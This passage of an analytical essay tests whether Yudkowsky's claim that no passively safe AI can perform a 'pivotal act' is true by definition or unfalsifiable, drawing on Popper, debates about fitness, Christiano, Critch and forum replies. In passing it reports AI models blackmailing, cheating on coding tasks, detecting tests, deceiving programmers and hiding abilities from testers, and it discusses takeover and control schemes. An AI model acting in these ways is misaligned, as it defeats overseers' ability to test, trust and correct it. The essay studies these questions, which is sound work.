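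Bob judges separately whether the box is safe and whether it is useful, and he gives different reasons for each. His estimate of a week or a month depends on how researchers at MIRI spend their time, which he would not need to know if a safe system were useless by definition. According to the dialogue's closing notes, people who try to work out in detail how a restricted AI would save the world also often discover that it "isn't actually very safe" or "isn't actually very useful".

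This reading fits MIRI's promise to make the oracle a high priority if anyone finds a world-saving use for it. It also fits *Relevant limited AI*, another Arbital article, which asks readers to propose an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. The article calls this an open problem, and adds that nobody has yet stated a plan that would save the world using only a superhuman ability to detect which theorems are provable. People don't ask for solutions that they have knowingly ruled out by definition. An open problem may still have no coherent solution, since people sometimes pose problems that turn out to be impossible, as the ancient Greeks did with squaring the circle.

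The oracle is a weaker counterexample than the aliens' bargain to the charge that the claim is true by definition. The oracle is safe because of its box, while the prover in the aliens' bargain lacks the ability to hurt anyone.

### The claim with danger defined separately

We can restate item 7 so that "dangerous" has nothing to do with saving the world. On this definition, a system is dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm to people if it were unaligned. Someone could check this by asking what the system could do to power grids, pathogens or voters, without having to ask whether it could stop other AI developers.

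Suppose for a moment that ability is a single scale. Let *h* be the most that people can manage without the AI, *k* the least ability that is enough to stop every other developer, and *d* the least ability at which an unaligned system could do catastrophic harm. A weak pivotal act exists if and only if

*h* < *k* < *d*

because developers could then build a system with ability *k*, which would be enough for the task but not enough for a catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepts that *h* is less than *k*, and thinks that *k* is at least as great as *d*. The charge that his claim is true by definition would be right if he had simply set *d* equal to *k*. But if *d* measures harm to people, the definitions don't tell us which of the two is larger.

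Ability isn't really a single scale, of course. A program can be far better than people at proving theorems and far worse at everything else, which is why Ngo was hopeful. The argument can do without the scale:

1. Stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power over the world, more than people have without AI.
2. Any system able to perform a pivotal act would also be able to do catastrophic harm if it were not aligned.
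3. A passively safe system could not do catastrophic harm, whatever its goals.
4. Therefore no passively safe system can perform a pivotal act.

Line 3 is true by definition, and the conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1, the power premise, supports line 2, the bridge premise, which few people would believe without it. If a single proof could stop every developer, as in the aliens' bargain, a harmless prover could perform a pivotal act and the bridge premise would be false.

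### How much power it takes to stop everyone

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons, which a few great powers have largely kept from spreading. Yudkowsky said this was partly because not every country has uranium to mine and because enrichment centrifuges remained difficult to build outside the most developed countries.

He said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if the facts about AGI were different. He would want more powerful AGI to produce no more wealth than weaker AGI, so that nobody had a reason to keep making it more powerful. He would also want AGI to consist entirely of hardware, so that nobody could make it cheaper with better software, and the button that destroyed the world to be "clearly labeled".

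Ngo cited OpenAI's measurement that better algorithms had made AI 44 times more efficient over seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that if governments controlled all the chips for training AI, and AGI was like a nuclear weapon in the ways he had listed, the great powers could keep control of it through seven years of progress at that rate. By the end of those seven years, a project that once took 44,000 chips would take 1,000, so many more groups could afford one. Yudkowsky worried more about a new approach to AI as important as deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, which took off after 2006. After such a change, governments might have to track individual chips.

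The power premise depends on supply chains, the pace of software research and how governments behave. Yudkowsky appealed to facts of this kind when Ngo suggested some pivotal acts in September 2021. Ngo first suggested monitoring every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, judging by how they behave in history books. He added that the AI would do little of the work, so if the plan were possible, people could already carry it out.

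Ngo also proposed arguments or demonstrations compelling enough to frighten world leaders into slowing AI development. Yudkowsky objected that this would be unsafe because it would take superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain for trying to align an AI. He might be wrong about what governments would accept, or about how persuasive an AI must be to change a president's mind, but neither mistake would be about the meaning of "pivotal act".

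### Which abilities come together

The bridge premise is about which abilities a system will have if it has certain others. Yudkowsky usually compares this to driving: an AI that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its builders want this, because the skills are nearly the same. He thinks the skills needed for a pivotal act similarly overlap with those needed to take over the world. But when he asked himself whether anyone could build an AI that drove red cars and was totally incapable of driving blue ones, he answered, "In principle, sure!" He argued that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, would probably produce an AI that could drive both before it produced one that could drive only red cars.

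He said much the same about nanotechnology. An AI might conceivably design nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised skills and no general ability to learn. He thought this possible, "but not by default". A vast number of shallow patterns might add up to a nanotechnology engineer that never learns enough to understand that humans are involved, and he rated this among the more plausible miracles that people could specify in advance.

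In this world, unlike the one with the aliens, stopping other developers would be as hard as it is now, and the nanomachines would still have to find and destroy their chips. But the AI would be harmless, because its skill at engineering would not come with the other abilities. So item 7 could be false either because a pivotal act is easy or because a hard one does not require a dangerous mind.

Ngo asked why designing a nanomachine was so different from predicting how a protein folds, which DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a good deal, because if the two tasks didn't differ in kind, people could perhaps build nanotechnology safely with a then-hypothetical AlphaFold 3. He thought they did differ. As he explained in the later conversation, he expected the designer to have to invent new concepts and decide which questions to ask, in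 areas where simulating a billion training examples would be impractical. He wondered how a system that could do this would fail to notice that the world contains people.

Even so, he could imagine being wrong. He said he could not absolutely rule out that a program might turn out to be a skilful scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, although it would surprise him.

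Premises of this kind have failed before. Scott Alexander reviewed the September conversation on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and recalled that in 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that an AI able to beat the best people at chess would also be smart enough to give up chess and study philosophy. Chess programs went on to beat everyone without being able to do philosophy. Hofstadter was wrong about which abilities go together, and people learned this by building the programs, not from the definition of "chess".

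After the later conversation, Soares identified two main disagreements. One was whether AI systems would acquire a "deep generality" that quickly made them frightening. The other was how easily people could end the acute risk period with politics, or with AI that wasn't frightening. These correspond closely to the bridge premise and the power premise.

### Where the charge still has some force

Some of Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo do sound like a definition. Ngo suggested that an AI might be safer if it only gave people a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a perfectly safe one-line program of this kind that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He added that he would answer any better plan either by pointing out how much the AI had to understand to find it and calling the AI dangerous, or by saying that the plan couldn't save the world.

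An engineer may expect every bridge design for a particular river to be either too weak or too expensive. That prediction covers even designs that nobody has drawn yet, but it could still be false, because people can measure strength and cost separately. Yudkowsky's prediction that every plan will be either too weak or too dangerous could also be false, so long as he judges usefulness and danger separately. If he called a plan dangerous only because it would work, his prediction would be true by definition.

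He came closer to doing that when he told Ngo that the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", not from how the AI does it. Soares tried to explain why in his notes on the conversation. He argued that a plan that forces history into a narrow range of outcomes must be able to correct its course when it meets obstacles, and that its steps must support one another, like the photons in a laser. He compared this to forming an accurate mental picture of a maze, which works only to the extent that the picture depends on where the walls are. He wrote that this should feel like "a fairly tautological claim".

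Only one step towards the bridge premise is nearly true by definition: a plan that succeeds despite obstacles can deal with obstacles. Soares suspected that Ngo accepted this step but disagreed with the next one, that only plans of this sort are strong enough to save the world. It takes a further argument to show that a system able to produce such plans could use them against people.

Other defenders of the claim may not rely on these premises. In his review, Alexander explains Yudkowsky's view by saying that if there were a safe and easy pivotal action, "we would have thought of it already". This is a claim about people's ability to think of things, and it is close to the argument that people can do whatever they can name. According to *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, useful AGI will not be passively safe, because it "would have the ability to destroy the world". A reader who saw only that sentence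 could easily take it for a definition of "useful". The aliens' bargain does not defend the claim of anyone who uses the word that way, because it shows only what Yudkowsky meant.

The standard for usefulness may also not be firmly fixed. A commenter on *Relevant limited AI* argued that it should be higher, because a safe AI that costs ten times as much to run as an unsafe one would not solve the problem unless people also coordinated very well to keep the cheaper AI out of use. The commenter attributed the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would improve. The reply agreed that the definition seemed to depend on beliefs about this, and said a warning would be added. If so, two people could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is useful enough, because they expect different things of its competitors. Their disagreement would be about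 the future and not just about words, but they might not notice this until each had said what they expected.

None of this establishes whether the premises are true, since a story about aliens is not evidence about chip factories or neural networks. Yudkowsky's confidence in the bridge premise came largely from what he called deep models of intelligence. When he asked himself whether he could explain how he knew that a harmless nanotechnology designer was unlikely, he answered, "I'm really not sure I can". He told Ngo that people who don't know how proving theorems works will imagine that it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo replied that the same ignorance can lead people to lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

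## The charge that no evidence could count against the claim

Someone can accept that item 7 is a claim about the world and still object to how its defenders treat it. A man may believe, as a matter of fact, that his favourite politician has never lied, and then explain away every recording that shows otherwise. His belief could easily have been false, but he would never find out. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky of something similar.

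### One example would be enough

In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper recalled the old Viennese cabinetmaker who took him on as an apprentice in 1922. The cabinetmaker had worked for many years on models of a perpetual motion machine. People told him nobody could make one, but he thought "once it's been made they'll talk different".

He was right about the logic. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper pointed out that the law of conservation of energy can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". He thought all natural laws forbid something, and that this is why evidence can refute them. One working perpetual motion machine would refute this law. But no evidence could refute the cabinetmaker's own belief that such a machine is possible, because however many models fail, the next might work, and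 nobody can search the whole universe.

Item 7 has the same form as the law. It rules out weak pivotal acts, so a single example would refute it. But nobody can refute an optimist who says only that a weak pivotal act must exist somewhere.

Popper also described how a "there is" claim can become testable. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Similarly, an optimist about weak pivotal acts can give other people something to check by saying which system would carry out the act, what it would do, and why it could do no great harm.

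Item 7 resembles what the mathematician Edmund Whittaker called "postulates of impotence" in physics, which Crease (2007) describes in *No-way physics*. Each asserts that every attempt to do a certain thing will fail, whatever the method. Whittaker thought that no finite number of experiments could establish such a postulate directly, but he did not think it was true by definition either. Crease adds that physicists who look for loopholes often end up clarifying the subject. In 1926, for example, Pascual Jordan suggested that a microscope frozen to absolute zero could measure an electron's exact position. This seems to have led Werner Heisenberg to think about how instruments disturb what they measure, and so to his uncertainty principle. Ngo's proposals similarly helped clarify item 7, because Yudkowsky had to say which part of each one would fail and why.

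Physicists have deduced most of thermodynamics from its postulates of impotence and checked the results countless times, but nobody has deduced a body of successful predictions from item 7. Its support comes from the power premise, the bridge premise, and the fact that people have looked for a counterexample and not found one.

### Changing the terms afterwards

A claim can have the logical form of a testable theory and still be protected from contrary evidence. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of the same book, Popper discusses the conventionalists, who held that scientists freely invent the laws of nature and then use them to decide what counts as a measurement. On this view a clock is accurate only if it moves as the laws of mechanics require, so no accurate clock could show that the laws are wrong. Popper thought this position was consistent and that nobody could argue a conventionalist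 out of it. He concluded that we can't tell whether a theory is open to refutation just by analysing its logical form, and that we also have to look at how its supporters respond when evidence seems to contradict it.

He listed four ways to rescue a theory: add an assumption, change a definition, distrust the experimenter, or question the theorist's ability. A defender of item 7 could use all four. Suppose a laboratory builds a narrow program that passes every safety test and produces a design for stopping all rival developers. The defender could suggest that a secret rival would escape, change the meaning of "passively safe", doubt the tests, or say that a cleverer person would see the danger.

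Popper didn't forbid all such replies, since experimenters, for instance, do make mistakes. He accepted an added assumption if it made the theory easier to test. Other people can investigate a defender's claim that any program able to produce this design could also design a lethal virus, but they can't investigate a claim that the program has a dangerous ability no test could ever reveal. Popper also thought we could ignore a bare appeal to arguments that somebody will discover in the future.

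Popper's rule about definitions matters most here. He allowed people to change definitions, but said they must then re-examine the theory as if it were new, and he ruled out "surreptitious alterations of usage". Suppose a harmless AI could hold off every rival for eighteen months, and a defender replied that only an effect lasting a billion years counts. By Popper's rule, item 7 as Yudkowsky wrote it would be false, because it requires only a year. The defender would have a new claim about a billion years, and would have to explain again why it matters, since developers might be very glad of eighteen months.

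The 2021 change to Arbital's definition does not break this rule, since a contributor made it openly and not to exclude a proposed act. Yudkowsky had also told Ngo that some discoveries would change his plans, such as a way to save the world with a theorem prover. Neither fact guarantees that he or other defenders would accept a counterexample, but both count against the view that he has shielded the claim from counterevidence from the start.

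### The precedent of "survival of the fittest"

Critics of Darwin's theory have long complained that "survival of the fittest" is either a tautology or untestable. If the fittest organisms are those that survive, the phrase means only that the survivors survive. This resembles the complaint that Yudkowsky calls a system dangerous because it could save the world.

In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a disposition. Salt is soluble even if it is never put in water, and an organism can be fit even if it dies young. When lightning kills one of two identical twins, the other may leave more offspring, but it was no fitter. Millstein (2016) defends this view in *Probability in Biology* and defines fitness as a probabilistic ability to survive and reproduce that rests on heritable physical traits. Her definition also specifies the environment, the population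 and the number of generations. A biologist can therefore study an insect's camouflage and estimate how well the insect will do before seeing what happens to it.

This reply makes it possible to explain survival by fitness without circularity. But if fitness is a tendency to leave offspring, the general principle that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring is still true by definition. One way out is to drop the principle from Darwin's theory. The theory would still include the claim that some organisms are fitter than others, which could have been false.

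Item 7 can be treated the same way, by defining danger as a disposition too, so that a system can be dangerous without ever harming anyone. As with fitness, one statement then becomes trivial, that a passively safe system could not cause a catastrophe, while the bridge premise remains factual.

This helps only if testers have evidence of danger besides the system's usefulness. They may treat usefulness as a warning sign, just as a biologist may treat many surviving offspring as a sign of fitness. But they must be willing to change their minds if other evidence shows that the system couldn't hurt many people. They also need to specify a time period, as Millstein's definition specifies a number of generations, because an act that is strong enough for one year may be too weak for ten.

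### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its main thesis is that developers who keep using anything like present training methods will produce AIs with goals very unlike ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

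Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. They write that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, and they don't ask for one.

Barnett and colleagues think the evidence from existing systems counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. They say millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are human rather than alien. They also credit the improvement between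 GPT-1 and GPT-5 to ordinary engineering, in which OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

The essay never mentions pivotal acts, and most of its evidence is irrelevant to them. That evidence is about what AIs want, but a passively safe system is safe whatever it wants. Even if every AI were kind, item 7 could still be true, since a kind but weak system might be unable to stop anybody. Item 7 would matter less, because developers could safely give the job to a powerful system.

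One of their arguments does come close to item 7. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between an agent that is powerless and one that can take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but could not wipe out humanity. If AIs pass through such a range, developers might look there for a pivotal act. But Microsoft can't stop every other company from building AGI either. The example supports the claim that a middle range exists, but it gives no reason to think that a system in that range could perform a pivotal act.

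### The replies to the essay

In *mechanize.work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. reproduces the essay on LessWrong with comments between its paragraphs. In reply to the point about everyday good behaviour, S.K. objects that no known model could yet survive without people or take over the world, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that the most advanced models probably detect when people are testing them. Yudkowsky had similarly predicted in his list that many alignment problems, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its programmers, would not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous.

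This is a good reason not to be reassured by polite chatbots, but it can't justify counting only the bad behaviour. S.K. also cites GPT-4o's strange obsession with spirals as evidence of alien drives. If such oddities make the theory more likely, their absence must make it less likely, at least slightly. The probability people assign to a theory before looking should be an average of the probabilities they would assign after each possible result, so if some results would raise it, others must lower it.

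On gradual improvement, S.K. points to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In it, a company improves its models step by step, and its staff fail to notice that one is misaligned until a more capable successor has become adversarial. S.K. adds that even *AI 2027* treats it as uncertain whether anyone would catch the successor. The story describes a way that testing and repair could fail, but it isn't evidence that they will.

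Another commenter on the essay replies that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and thinks it silly to answer them by saying that there is no empirical evidence. That is fair if the critic has ignored the argument. But logic only takes us from premises to a conclusion, so although the step from the bridge premise to item 7 is valid, we still need some reason to believe the bridge premise.

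*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the charge of unfalsifiability and considers what could remove it. If researchers could fully read a neural network's internal workings, they might be able to rule out hidden deception. The post calls this a very high bar, and notes that pessimists could still say that future AIs will be different. It adds that sceptics disagree about why AI will be safe, though in its view the history of other technologies supports the sceptics.

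Barnett had made the same complaint about MIRI before the essay, and some people answered that whether a view is falsifiable depends on which rival view it is compared with. Pessimists did make risky predictions against people who thought AGI was impossible or very distant. But pessimists and the optimists who expected the same machines and a better outcome made no risky predictions against each other, so on this view the complaint applies equally to both.

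Item 7 is less open to this charge than the thesis about alien goals, because it concerns what systems can do. People can measure that more easily than what a system would want if it were far more powerful. Yudkowsky also accepts that weak systems can teach us something. In item 3 of his list, he writes that we can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from systems too weak to kill us.

### What people can test before anyone acts

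The claim is still hard to test in practice, because the only conclusive way to show that a pivotal act works is to carry it out, and nobody can do so repeatedly. Yudkowsky points out that developers would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, since other people would notice. Popper thought that scientists should give up a theory only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not because of a few stray observations. By that standard, even a successful pivotal act would be an awkward refutation, because it would happen only once.

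However, anyone who proposes a weak pivotal act is making several separate claims:

1. People cannot do the task without the AI.
2. The AI can do its part of the task.
3. The AI could not do catastrophic harm, whatever its goals.
4. Once somebody has done the task, no rival can build an AGI that destroys the world.

Experts can test the first by attempting the task themselves. Developers can test the second in a laboratory, and the third by trying to get the AI to do harmful things under controlled conditions. All these tests are repeatable, which addresses Popper's worry about single events.

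The fourth claim cannot be tested in advance. An experiment could show that a nanomachine finds and destroys the chips in one sealed building, but not how governments would respond if it did so everywhere. People can only forecast that from what they know of supply chains and how states have behaved.

The order of the tests matters too. Suppose a developer uses an AI to stop every rival, nothing terrible happens, and nobody examined the AI beforehand. A defender of item 7 could say that the AI was dangerous all along and happened to have good goals. Critics could answer this only if testers had already established the third claim.

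Yudkowsky's warning about problems that appear only in stronger systems has less force here, because the testers would be examining the system they planned to use rather than predicting the behaviour of a more powerful successor. The system might still conceal some of its abilities from them.

Tests of this kind could also support Yudkowsky. If every system that became good enough at a relevant task could also do catastrophic harm, each one would make the bridge premise more plausible. Finding a system that was good enough at the task but harmless would cast serious doubt on the premise, even if nobody ever used that system. So people can gather evidence for and against item 7 well before anyone attempts a pivotal act, although they may not be able to settle it.

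A claim can be hard to test without being false or empty. One LessWrong commenter, writing about predictions of AI catastrophe in general, suggested that people should instead be suspicious when somebody is highly confident in such a claim. That criticism seems to apply to item 7, because the fourth claim alone leaves more room for doubt than Yudkowsky's wording allows.

### How much a failed search shows

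Yudkowsky's most direct evidence is that nobody has named a weak pivotal act. He thinks this is because none exist. But it could also be that few people have looked, that they looked in the wrong places, or that somebody found one and kept quiet.

We can work out how much the failure should count. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a weak pivotal act exists. Let *s* be the probability that the search would have found one and made it known, if there were one to find. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

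*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose that *p* is 50%. If the search was so thorough that *s* is 90%, its failure lowers the probability to about 9%. If *s* is 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%. If naming an act were enough to disqualify it, as in the argument from the 2022 question thread, *s* would be zero and the failure would leave the probability at 50%.

Several things suggest that *s* was low in 2022. In his list, Yudkowsky says that people have looked, but doesn't say who they were, how long they spent or which candidates they considered. His original text said that nobody "in this community" had named a weak pivotal act, and the community was small. The edition on MIRI's website leaves out the words "in this community", which makes the search sound wider than it was.

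Someone who found a weak pivotal act might also have hesitated to publish it, for fear of offending the public. Yudkowsky left one pivotal act unnamed. Such reluctance would make the lack of published examples weaker evidence that none exist. Still, a way to save the world with a harmless AI would be extremely valuable, so its discoverer would have strong reasons to tell at least a few developers in private, and Yudkowsky would probably have heard about it.

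Chemists failed to find hafnium until they knew what properties to expect, so their earlier failures were poor evidence that it didn't exist. People looking for a weak pivotal act in 2022 had the same difficulty, since they had to guess which abilities future systems would gain first and which dangerous ones would come with them. Each system that becomes very good at one thing while remaining harmless gives people new candidates to consider, which earlier searchers had no particular reason to think of.

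The main reason to reject perpetual motion was that conservation of energy had held up wherever people measured it, so a physicist who had never heard of the cabinetmaker's models would still have expected them to fail. Likewise, the failed search for a weak pivotal act gives some support to item 7, but too little to justify Yudkowsky's level of confidence, most of which has to come from the power premise and the bridge premise.

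## The view that the definition sets the wrong bar

People can also accept item 7 and deny that it matters much. It rules out a harmless AI that could remove the danger with a single act, but still allows for many smaller uses of AI that each make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Doctors have similarly helped people live much longer without having one medicine that cures every disease.

Whether this view is consistent depends on what counts as one act. Suppose that passively safe AIs carry out acts *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ, which together would stop every other developer, although none would do so by itself. No member of *S* would then belong to *P*, so item 7 would be true even though the programme as a whole worked. A defender of item 7 could reply that the whole programme is one very large act. Item 7 would then imply that the programme could not work, and the critic would have to dispute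 item 7 itself and not just its importance. Yudkowsky's wording, in which "you do something" with an AGI, suggests one developer with one plan. It doesn't obviously cover thousands of people using different systems over many years.

### Christiano's gradual route

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that not building it would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided".

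Christiano lists three ways aligned AI could make an unaligned one less dangerous. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Free energy here seems to mean opportunities that nobody has taken yet. For example, if aligned systems had already repaired most of the world's insecure computers, a rogue AI would find fewer to seize. Christiano thinks these could reduce the risk a great deal, even though "no particular act needs to be pivotal".

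All three ways use aligned systems, so they don't avoid the need for alignment, and Christiano doesn't claim they do. But they require less than Yudkowsky does. Someone who has aligned a research assistant has not necessarily aligned a machine that could burn all GPUs, and on Christiano's view the assistant would already be worth having.

He also expects AI to become very useful, including for alignment research, before it is catastrophically dangerous. Systems will suggest ideas, identify their flaws and propose changes, making only small contributions at first. By the time they can double the pace of AI research, he thinks they can also greatly speed up alignment work. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this does not remove the problem, since if people can't solve alignment there is little reason to assume AIs will. But because AI would speed up work on alignment as well as on more powerful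 systems, he rejects the argument that self-improving AI would quickly become lethal.

As in the third section, *k* is the least ability needed to stop every other developer, and *d* is the least ability at which an unaligned system could do catastrophic harm. A weak pivotal act requires *k* to be less than *d*. Christiano's argument requires only that systems below *d* can do a lot of good, which could be true even if *k* were far above *d*.

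How much AI helps with alignment research depends on whether people can check its work. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as arguing that humans could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI could produce a great deal of alignment research without making anyone safer. Christiano replies that in virtually every field it is much easier to check an answer than to produce one.

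Christiano also objects to the plans that the high bar encourages. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict computers worldwide could dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks influencing policy by traditional means is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive, though success on that scale would be historically unusual. In his view, people who look only for acts large enough to count as pivotal will tend to overlook this option and choose a much more dangerous one.

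### The same machines, built by many people

Critch also accepts item 7, but he concludes from it that nobody should plan to carry out a pivotal act alone, because a single actor cannot do it safely. Yudkowsky instead wants somebody to align an AI powerful enough to carry one out.

Critch's example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. The machines would be the same in both cases. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would make the world safe, so that they can concentrate on who puts it in place.

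Critch prefers the process for two reasons. Many actors can make the change piece by piece. They would also cause less alarm, and no laboratory would have to recruit people willing to invade other companies' property. He adds that the head of a technology company might reasonably wonder whether such employees would one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

Yudkowsky was not convinced that the process would be gentler. In the comments under Critch's essay, he asked how the operators would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use against countries that refused to submit. Dividing the work between governments does not answer those questions, but it reduces what each AI has to be able to do. One system might look for security flaws and another might help design the emitters, and neither would need the ability to take over the world. If Item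 7 is read as a claim about a single act by a single AI, it leaves open whether a set of such systems would be enough.

### Two boxes or a sliding scale

Commenters argued about the same issue in June 2022 under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The commenter who complained about dividing continuous scales into two categories wanted people to stop using the term altogether, arguing that it puts an artificial break in the range of possible actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. The commenter called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

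A defender of the term replied that AGI is new, so a lack of precedents shows very little. Heroic acts may seldom work in complex situations, but people can't use that rule of thumb to predict the exceptions. The defender saw no smooth path from 2022 to a wonderful future without major deliberate actions, and expected humanity to die unless somebody used new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

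The critic accepted that heroic acts can work. A team of armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and stopping the reactor safely. But engineers make nuclear plants safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not lead to the next. The critic thought most of the safety of AI would come from similar work, and that developers would come to want some of it because aligned systems perform better. The critic did not claim that this would be enough.

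*Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post from the same month, traces many disagreements about AI safety to different expectations about sudden jumps in ability. It describes people who imagine a cliff, with weak systems and "weak acts" on one side and strong systems and "pivotal acts" on the other. If abilities grow gradually instead, there will be systems in between, which might be somewhat better than people in an important field but still bad at planning how to kill them. The post lists item 7 among the parts of Yudkowsky's argument that depend heavily on a jump.

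One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that however slowly AI improves, at some point it becomes able to kill everyone, and at some point it and its operators become able to perform a pivotal act. On this reading, Yudkowsky is claiming only that the first point comes earlier. This seems right, since *k* can be greater than *d* on a smooth scale. So gradual progress does not refute item 7. But it does give people more time with systems that are useful and not yet deadly, which is a reason to care about acts that are not pivotal.

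### Arbital's deck of cards

The critic's complaint about boxes applies more directly to the size of an act. In Arbital's deck, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, going from 10% red aces to 90% is pivotal, but going from 50% to 51% is not. Neither is a card that makes the dealer 1% slower, or one that adds or removes an ordinary card. Arbital's joker, which permanently prevents any ace from appearing, would be enormously important but not necessarily good, since humanity would then never have a superintelligence, good or bad.

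Arbital sets no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty. Eighty one-point gains would together raise the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90%, but none of them would count as pivotal under its definition.

Arbital's other test is whether an act changes "the nature of the game" or merely adds to a large pool of good things. Contributions to alignment research can pass or fail this test. The article counts the fifty researchers running as fast software as pivotal, because they could do unhurried work that nobody else could, but not the sealed theorem prover, which Bob thought would gain MIRI a month at most. An AI that gave alignment researchers an extra five years would fall between the two, and Christiano's hopes rest largely on such systems.

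A category can be useful even if its boundary is vague. People can tell a child from an adult, although nobody grows up on a particular day. The concern on Arbital about grant applicants is also a practical reason for ignoring small gains. But a rule that helps funders choose between grants may be a poor guide to whether humanity can survive by small steps.

### Ten small measures

Some invented numbers show how far small steps could go. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and people take ten measures that work independently, each of which removes 15% of whatever risk remains. The first lowers the risk from 50% to 42.5%. The tenth lowers it by less than two points, because by then little is left to remove. After all ten the risk is

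0.50 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.098

or about 10%. The chance of a good outcome has risen from 50% to 90%. A single act would have to remove about 80% of the risk to do as much.

None of the ten looks pivotal. Even the first adds only 7.5 points, which is much closer to Arbital's example of a merely desirable card than to its example of a pivotal one. Anyone who kept only pivotal measures would discard measures like this, even though fourteen of them would together reduce the risk from 90% to below 10%. That is at least as large an effect as that of the card that turns a deck with 10% red aces into one with 90%.

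The result depends on the word "independently". Another commenter on the "Pivotal Acts" post, who was unsure whether people need the term, warned that many vague plans sound helpful but won't end the acute risk period "even if you stack them all up together". One reason could be that the same AI defeats all of them.

Suppose that 20 of the original 50 points of risk come from an AI so capable that none of the measures would hinder it, and that each measure removes a quarter of what remains of the other 30. The first measure still lowers the risk from 50% to 42.5%, but the later ones do much less.

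| Measures taken | Risk if all of it can be reduced | Risk if 20 points are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 20.1% |

Someone who studied only the first measure could not tell which column they were in. Yudkowsky would presumably count nearly all the risk as out of reach, because he expects the danger to come from a system far more capable than the people opposing it.

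Nuclear plants have this problem too. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out almost all the backup generators, so having several did not help. The AI immune system could fail in a similar way. A commenter on Critch's essay argued that engineers can already make certain simple, special-purpose computers practically impossible to hack. Another doubted that this would work for a system that detects rogue AIs, because such a system must process complicated information from outside and accept frequent updates. If an AI could stop the detector from raising the alarm, it would not matter how many emitters governments had installed.

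A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* pointed to a different difficulty. Defenders may need nearly all of their measures to work, because they would have to be ready for engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, attempts to trick countries into nuclear war, and other threats. The people building these defences also face problems that a rogue AI does not. They must obey laws and persuade governments to prepare for dangers that may never arrive, and they may hesitate to trust their own AIs with, for instance, full access to the computers that control nuclear weapons.

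If ten defences each guard against a different threat, and each has a 90% chance of holding, all ten hold only about 35% of the time. The commenter thought people would probably survive one failure, unless it was the defence against nanobots. Ignoring that exception, the chance that at most one of the ten fails is about 74%. So ten good measures may leave people fairly safe or in great danger, depending on whether they guard against the same threat or different ones.

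### Lowering the danger and ending it

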